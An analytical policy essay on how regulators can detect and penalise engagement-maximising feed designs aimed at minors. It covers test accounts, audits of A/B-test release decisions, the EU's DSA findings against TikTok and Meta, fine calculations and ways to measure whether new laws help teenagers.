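A regulator enforcing a rule on engagement targets needs to know why a company chose the version of the feed that a 15-year-old sees. The app doesn't show this, although anyone with a phone can see whether autoplay is off or the app locks at midnight. The company can rename the target, as Meta did with its "milestones". It can also remove the target from the ranking code but still choose between versions of the feed by how long teenagers stay.

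The table lists six checks in order of the access they need.

| Check | Access needed | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts posing as minors | None | Features, defaults and what the feed reacts to | Aims, and how real minors use the product |
| Data donated by users | The users' consent | Real use, including at night | Why the feed chose each item |
| Company documents and staff goals | Inspection powers or a lawsuit | What managers expected of staff | Targets nobody wrote down |
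| Model objectives and input lists | The code, and engineers to explain it | What the software predicts and maximises | Choices between versions |
| Logs of A/B tests | The company's experiment records | Which results led to a release | Ideas dropped before a test |
| Experiments ordered by the regulator | Control over the product | What the target does to minors | Intent |

### Checks from outside

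Prosecutors and campaigners already use test accounts. In 2023 investigators for New Mexico's attorney general posed as users under 14 on Facebook and Instagram and reported receiving explicit material and contact from adults, according to PYMNTS. Test accounts like these show what can reach a child, but researchers also need a comparison account that behaves differently to show how a feed reacts to a child's behaviour.

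Amnesty International used such comparisons on TikTok. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) refers to two Amnesty studies of how the feed leads children who engage with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. For the first, in 2023, Amnesty and its partners ran automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five or six hours, almost half the videos shown to accounts that had watched mental health videos were about mental health and potentially harmful. That was roughly ten times the volume in the feeds of accounts that had shown no interest in the topic.

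The same design can test a ban on implicit signals. An inspector sets up two accounts with the same stated age, location and followed accounts. One watches every football video to the end and skips the rest after two seconds, while the other watches everything for ten seconds. Neither likes, searches for or follows anything new. If the feed ignores watch time, both accounts should get about the same number of football videos. Suppose the first gets 45 football videos in its next 200 and the second gets 15. Feeds vary by chance, so the inspector also needs pairs of accounts that behave identically, for comparison. If those pairs rarely differ by more than 8 football videos, a gap of 30 is strong evidence that the company is using watch time.

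Finding no gap proves less than finding one. Test accounts have no friends and little history, so a company could recognise them and treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars lowered their emissions when their software detected a test. A company that treated test accounts like any others could also pass while keeping its target. If it had picked the feed's design because teenagers stayed longest with it, both accounts would get that design and the inspector would see no difference.

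Data from real users fill some of these gaps. People in the EU can demand a copy of their data under the General Data Protection Regulation and pass it on to researchers. Savvas Zannettou and colleagues (2024) collected the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users this way, covering 9.2 million videos. They found that average daily use rose the longer people had been on the app. If enough minors donated their data, a regulator could see how late they watch and how often they open the app without relying on the company's summary. But volunteers are not typical users, children need a parent's agreement to take part, and the company decides what the exported file contains.

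Researchers can also run experiments with volunteers. In 2022, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied nearly 23,000 YouTube users who had installed a browser extension, and found that pressing "not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations. Such experiments are one of the best outside tests available for a rule that gives stated preferences priority, as the proposed EU KIDS Act would, because they show whether the buttons work without relying on the company's description of them.

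### Documents and code

Inspectors who can demand documents should start with the ones managers use every week: staff goals, bonus formulas, dashboards and the forms on which teams request a release. The Meta trials showed how much such documents can reveal. But staff who expect an inspector to read their messages will write fewer of them, or delete them. In a lawsuit brought by the games company Epic, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats. The rule should therefore require companies to keep release records for several years. It should also protect employees who report a hidden target. Béjar and Volichenko, who both used to work at Meta, told juries things that no test account could have found.

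An inspector with access to the code can see what each model is trained to predict, which data it receives and how the formula combines its predictions. The DSA lets the Commission require very large platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems. The inspector can then rerun a sample of minors' feeds without the implicit signals and count how many items change, as the model clause for feeds requires. Because companies change their ranking continually, the inspector should choose the sample dates and not announce them beforehand.

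A company's code can prove that a product uses a forbidden input, but it is much weaker evidence that the product has no forbidden target. Likes and replies can stand in for watch time, and when a company chooses between two versions of a product, the code of the chosen version doesn't show how the company made the choice.

### A worked audit of release decisions

That choice leaves evidence in the logs of A/B tests. Suppose a video service ran 200 tests in a year on its feed for minors, and each test tracked their time on the service and a measure of wellbeing, such as the share who did not regret their visit. In 120 tests, the two measures moved in the same direction or hardly moved. The auditor looks at the other 80, where the company had to choose between them.

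| Effect of the change on minors | Tested | Released | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time, lower wellbeing | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Less time, higher wellbeing | 40 | 6 | 15% |

Under the company's written policy, wellbeing comes first. If staff had followed it, they would have released few changes from the first row and most of those from the second. If they had decided on grounds unrelated to either measure, about 18 of the 36 releases would have come from each row. Instead, 30 came from the first row and 6 from the second. With equal chances of release, a gap this large would occur less than once in a million years of such testing. Something connected with longer use made a release more likely, despite the policy.

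The auditor still has to rule out innocent explanations, because "something connected with longer use" may not be the time itself. Many changes that raise use also fix faults. An app that stops crashing gets more use, some of it late at night, and a company would release the fix anyway. The next table splits the same 80 changes in a way that would clear the company.

| | More time, lower wellbeing | Less time, higher wellbeing |
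|---|---|---|
| Repairs a fault | 29 of 32 released | 2 of 2 released |
| Other changes | 1 of 8 released | 4 of 38 released |
| All changes | 30 of 40 (75%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |

In both columns, the company released nearly all repairs and about one in ten other changes. The overall gap exists only because repairs were much more common in the first column. If the gap had remained among both repairs and other changes, repairs would not have explained it. The auditor should run the same check for costs, legal duties and advertising revenue, though revenue is a poor excuse if it rose only because teenagers stayed longer.

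A company that tests one product on everybody may also have released a change because adults liked it, without looking at the figures for minors. The auditor can check whether the company's decisions follow the adults' results more closely than the minors'. Even if they do, the company has to explain why it didn't release the change to adults only.

Some tests may also be variants of one idea. If 25 of the 30 releases were versions of the same new video player, the company made closer to one decision than 25, so the odds of less than one in a million no longer apply. The auditor should group related tests and count each group once.

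Companies are likely to answer that their wellbeing results were too noisy to act on. This is often true, because detecting a small effect takes many survey answers. Noise would explain why staff disregarded wellbeing, but not why they released changes in one row more often than in the other. Staff who disregarded both wellbeing and time spent would have released both rows equally often. If, among the tests in which wellbeing did not move, the company released most of the changes that raised time spent and few of those that lowered it, staff were counting time in a change's favour.

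A company that knows how the audit works could test 60 trivial changes that each cut a minor's daily use by one second and release them all, which would lift the second row from 15% to 66%. The auditor should therefore add up minutes as well as count decisions. If each of the original changes moved daily use by half a minute, the 30 releases that increased use added 15 minutes, the 6 that reduced it removed 3 minutes, and the 60 trivial ones removed 1 minute in total, so use still rose by 11 minutes a day. The company could also run its real tests outside the log, so the auditor has to compare the log with the system that assigns users to test groups.

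The audit cannot detect ideas that staff abandoned before testing because they expected use to fall. Any such ideas would make the company's true preference for time spent stronger than it appears from the log. A practical rule could require the company to justify its releases one by one if the gap exceeds, say, 20 percentage points and each row has at least 30 separate decisions. Such a gap would not prove a breach on its own.

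### Experiments ordered by the regulator

None of these checks measures how much more time minors spend on a product because of an engagement target, or whether they sleep less as a result. To find out, a regulator has to order the experiment that sceptics ask for, in which randomly chosen schools get a feed without such a target.

Such an experiment can't show what managers intended. As with holdouts, the company could neglect one version, so an outside engineer should check that both get the same maintenance. The DSA gives the Commission wide powers to demand data and explanations but doesn't expressly mention ordering an experiment, so a legislature that wants its regulator to have this power should state it in the law. The result also supplies the figure needed to set a fine that exceeds the company's gain.

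### The European case against TikTok

In the leading case so far, the European Commission preliminarily found on 6 February 2026 that TikTok's design breached the DSA. To reach this finding, investigators analysed TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to requests for information, reviewed the scientific literature and interviewed experts, including some on behavioural addiction (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

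The Commission considered that TikTok had neither adequately assessed the risks of its design nor taken effective measures against them. In its view, TikTok's risk assessment disregarded "important indicators of compulsive use", such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission did not accuse TikTok of having an engagement target, so it does not have to prove the company's aim, only that the company left an available warning sign out of its assessment.

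The second indicator is return frequency, which short-video firms report as a sign of satisfaction, while the Commission treats it as a possible symptom of harm. Neither interpretation is reliable without asking users, but a company that already counts visits to judge its products can hardly argue that counting them to assess risk is impractical.

The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and said it would challenge them by every means available. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's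 parent company. ByteDance reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in sales in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

The Commission has since issued further preliminary findings, on the protection of minors in July and on the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed on 6 November, according to Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. A user who presses "not interested" under a weight-loss video may still get others like it, according to Loupia (2026) in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a final decision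 on any of the three preliminary findings.

On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, after proceedings that began in May 2024. This view relates more closely to engagement targets. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the Commission faults Meta for disregarding information about minors' night-time use and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. It also found that teenagers can easily dismiss the time-management tools, including those that are on by default. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

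The phrase "less engagement-oriented" would be hard to enforce as it stands, because Meta could lower the weight of watch time by a tenth and claim to comply. A final decision should state how the Commission will measure the change, for example through the leave-out test or the share of time-raising changes that Meta releases.

Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission must also consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta finding as contestable and the finding's importance as mainly strategic and symbolic. More specific law would help settle the legal basis. A week before the KIDS Act proposal, a senior EU official said that a clear list of duties could also make enforcement under the DSA faster (Brandstätter, *Online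 platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*, 2026).

### Supervision and the burden of proof

The KIDS Act, still a proposal in early December 2026, would rely on existing authorities for enforcement. Galissaire explains that Article 34 would put app stores and social media, video-sharing and gaming platforms under the DSA's enforcement system, and AI companions and general chatbots under the AI Act's. Member states would choose authorities for games that are not platforms, and data protection authorities would keep their own role.

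Splitting supervision between two authorities will cause trouble when a chatbot is part of a social network. If the bot messages a 14-year-old to restart a conversation and she then scrolls through her feed for an hour, one authority supervises the message and another the feed. Each might find little wrong with the part it supervises. Article 34 calls for coordination, and the simplest form would be a joint file on each company, with one authority responsible for requesting the company's test logs.

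Rijo reports that large platforms would also have to file audited compliance plans within 30 days. In that time an auditor can check whether a company has a sensible procedure for release decisions, but not how staff apply it, so the following year's audit matters more. Article 10 of the proposal would make that later audit easier by requiring recommender systems to have evaluation metrics for quality, safety and mental-health outcomes. If a company has to record these metrics for each version, it will have the data for the wellbeing column that the release audit needs.

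The Commission presents the KIDS Act as reversing the burden of proof, so that platforms would have to show that they are safe by design. An expert panel had recommended this in a July 2026 report, which Schaefer (2026) describes in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*. Tech Policy Press's *Europe wants platforms to prove they are safe for children* considers it the panel's most significant proposal.

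One argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the company holds nearly all the evidence, but nobody can prove a product harmless. A company could comply with every rule and still be unable to show that no teenager lost sleep over its feed, so a regulator could punish whichever firm it disliked. A narrower reversal avoids this problem. The regulator would first have to show a suspicious pattern, such as the gap of 75% against 15%, and the company would then have to explain the particular decisions behind it, which a firm with honest records can do.

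Meta's settlement with the US states, which took effect in August 2026, relies on a single auditor for supervision. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor gets access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and may take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. According to MLex, whistleblowers regard the provision as imperfect but important, and New Mexico did not get an equivalent in the court order it won in August.

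Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit for people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents will not see the data. Béjar objected that the level of harm "cannot be what Meta says it is" and that someone independent has to measure it. The audit also leaves a gap on engagement targets, because the auditor checks whether Meta has carried out the agreed terms, and the main terms cover time limits, notifications, like counts and age checks. Meta could pass on all of these and continue to choose its ranking by how long teenagers stay.

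### Penalties and the value of extra use

A fine deters a company only if the expected cost of breaking the rule exceeds the gain. If G is the gain, F the fine and p the chance of having to pay it, the condition is

p × F > G

Companies don't publish what they earn from minors, so any estimate of G is rough. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues (2023) used public surveys and industry figures to estimate that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion in 2022 from 16.7 million American users under 18, or roughly $290 each. If an engagement target accounts for 4% of the time these users spend on Instagram, and revenue rises in proportion, the target is worth about $190 million a year, or $11.50 per child. If an investigation and the appeals take four years, G is about $770 million, or $46 per child.

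| Possible penalty | Size | Chance of paying above which the breach loses money |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law, from 25 January 2027 | Up to $5,000 per violation | 0.9%, if each child is one violation |
| California's AB 1709, under challenge | Up to $50,000 per child | 0.09% |
| A fine like the EU's €120 million against X in December 2025 | About $140 million | None: the breach pays even if the fine is certain |
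| An EU fine at the 6% limit | About $11 billion | 7% |

The EU rows compare European fines with American revenue and are included only to give a sense of scale. Politis' *EU Demands Meta Dismantle "Addictive" Design on Facebook and Instagram* puts the possible fine on Meta at more than €11 billion. The fine on X, the first under the DSA, concerned verification badges, advertising records and data access.

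On paper, penalties per child are by far the best deterrent. But $5,000 for each of a million New York teenagers would be $5 billion, and a judge is unlikely to impose that for a ranking method that added two minutes of use a day. Companies know this and will expect to pay less than the maximum. A more credible formula would multiply the estimated gain to allow for the chance of escaping detection. If regulators catch one breach in three, the fine has to be more than three times the gain, here about $2.3 billion.

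Delay can also make a breach profitable, since each year adds another $190 million to the gain. The DSA allows periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with a decision. These penalties stop the gain from growing after the decision, but not during the years before it.

The Meta settlement's maximum of $17.2 billion is about nine times what a 4% engagement target among American minors would earn in ten years, although *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the settlement will cost the company about three months' profit. The payments resolve many other claims too, so they are not a fine for an engagement target. Still, a company that expected to pay on that scale for such a target alone would have good reason to give it up.

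### Trade secrets, staff, small firms and foreign services

Companies will say that ranking code and test results are trade secrets, and some are. A rival could learn a lot from a list of 200 experiments and their effects. The regulator can read the full log under a duty of confidentiality and publish only totals. A rival could learn nothing about how a feed works from the four numbers in the release audit (30 of 40 and 6 of 40), and parents could use them to compare services. The confidentiality of the Meta audits should not have to cover figures like these.

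Staffing is a more serious limit. The Commission planned to have about 200 people working on the DSA by the end of 2025, to oversee more than twenty of the world's largest online services for every kind of risk, from counterfeit goods to election interference. Most US attorneys general have far fewer engineers, if any. The DSA partly addresses the staffing shortage by charging very large platforms a supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Regulators can also save work by checking a random sample of release decisions, as tax offices do with returns, and by sharing one technical team among several states, as the committee in the Meta settlement could.

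Small firms run too few tests to produce the same evidence. With five tests in each row, 4 releases in one and 1 in the other would look as lopsided as 75% against 15%, but chance alone would give a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in ten. The European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026) notes that the DSA applies to most platforms except micro and small enterprises, which under EU law have fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A blanket exemption would be a mistake for companion apps, because a dozen people can run a product that teenagers talk to every night. Small firms could keep a one-page record for each release, and the regulator could check them with test accounts, which cost it little and the firm nothing.

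A foreign service may have no office, staff or money within the regulator's reach. The DSA requires providers outside the EU to appoint a legal representative whom authorities can hold liable, though a small companion app might ignore this requirement. Regulators can still act against foreign companies. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. If a provider doesn't respond, the remaining option is to have Apple and Google remove the app from their stores. Removal doesn't affect websites, so some of the worst products will stay available to teenagers who look for them.

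### Learning whether minors are better off

A company can comply fully with a rule that does nothing for children. Mandated experiments can measure a rule's effect on one service, but not what happens when teenagers move to another. Researchers can study that by comparing states whose laws take effect on different dates.

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used the same approach to study Facebook itself, which reached American colleges at different times starting in 2004. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that had not, and found that access worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

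New York's restrictions on personalised feeds take effect on 25 January 2027. Suppose a survey asks 13- to 17-year-olds whether they often stay on social media longer than they want to, and produces these invented results.

| | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2027 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 40% | 34% | −6 |
| States without a feed law | 41% | 39% | −2 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | −4 |

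Someone looking only at New York's figures would attribute a 6-point change to the law, but the other states changed by 2 points too. The remaining 4 points are the law's effect only if New York would otherwise have changed by the same amount as the other states. Researchers can test this by checking whether the states changed by similar amounts in earlier years. They can also compare 17-year-olds in New York with 18-year-olds there, who can have a personalised feed without a parent's consent.

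Meta's settlement complicates the comparison because it requires product changes in nearly every state by about the end of February 2027, five weeks after New York's law starts. Texas has a separate agreement, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Changes that are the same in New York and the comparison states largely cancel out, but they leave less for the state law to improve. TikTok and YouTube have not signed the settlement. While that remains true, researchers should also look separately at teenagers who mainly use those services.

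Later laws make the comparison stronger, but the comparison group should contain only states whose laws have not yet started. Minnesota's bill has a start date of 1 July 2027. Suppose the New York and Minnesota laws each reduce the share by 2 points in their first year and by another 4 in their second. A researcher who compares Minnesota's first year with New York's second would subtract a 4-point improvement from a 2-point one and wrongly conclude that Minnesota's law did harm.

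A company may also apply one state's rules across the country to save money. Teenagers in every state would then benefit, and a comparison between states would show no effect. Researchers therefore need to know which version of each service ran in each state, and the rule should require companies to report this.

Precision is also limited more by the number of states than by the number of teenagers surveyed. If a state's result typically moves by 2 points a year for reasons unrelated to the law, an effect of 4 points in New York alone is barely distinguishable from chance, even with 50,000 survey answers. Data from several states with similar laws, or from several years, would give a much clearer result.

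Surveys have to begin before the laws take effect, to collect baseline figures. New York has until 24 January 2027 to do this. The main federal survey of American high-school students usually takes place in the spring of odd-numbered years, so its 2027 round will come only weeks after New York's start date, too early to show much. The next is due in 2029. A state that wants an answer sooner has to pay for its own survey, ask the same questions in a neighbouring state and record night-time use as well as regret.
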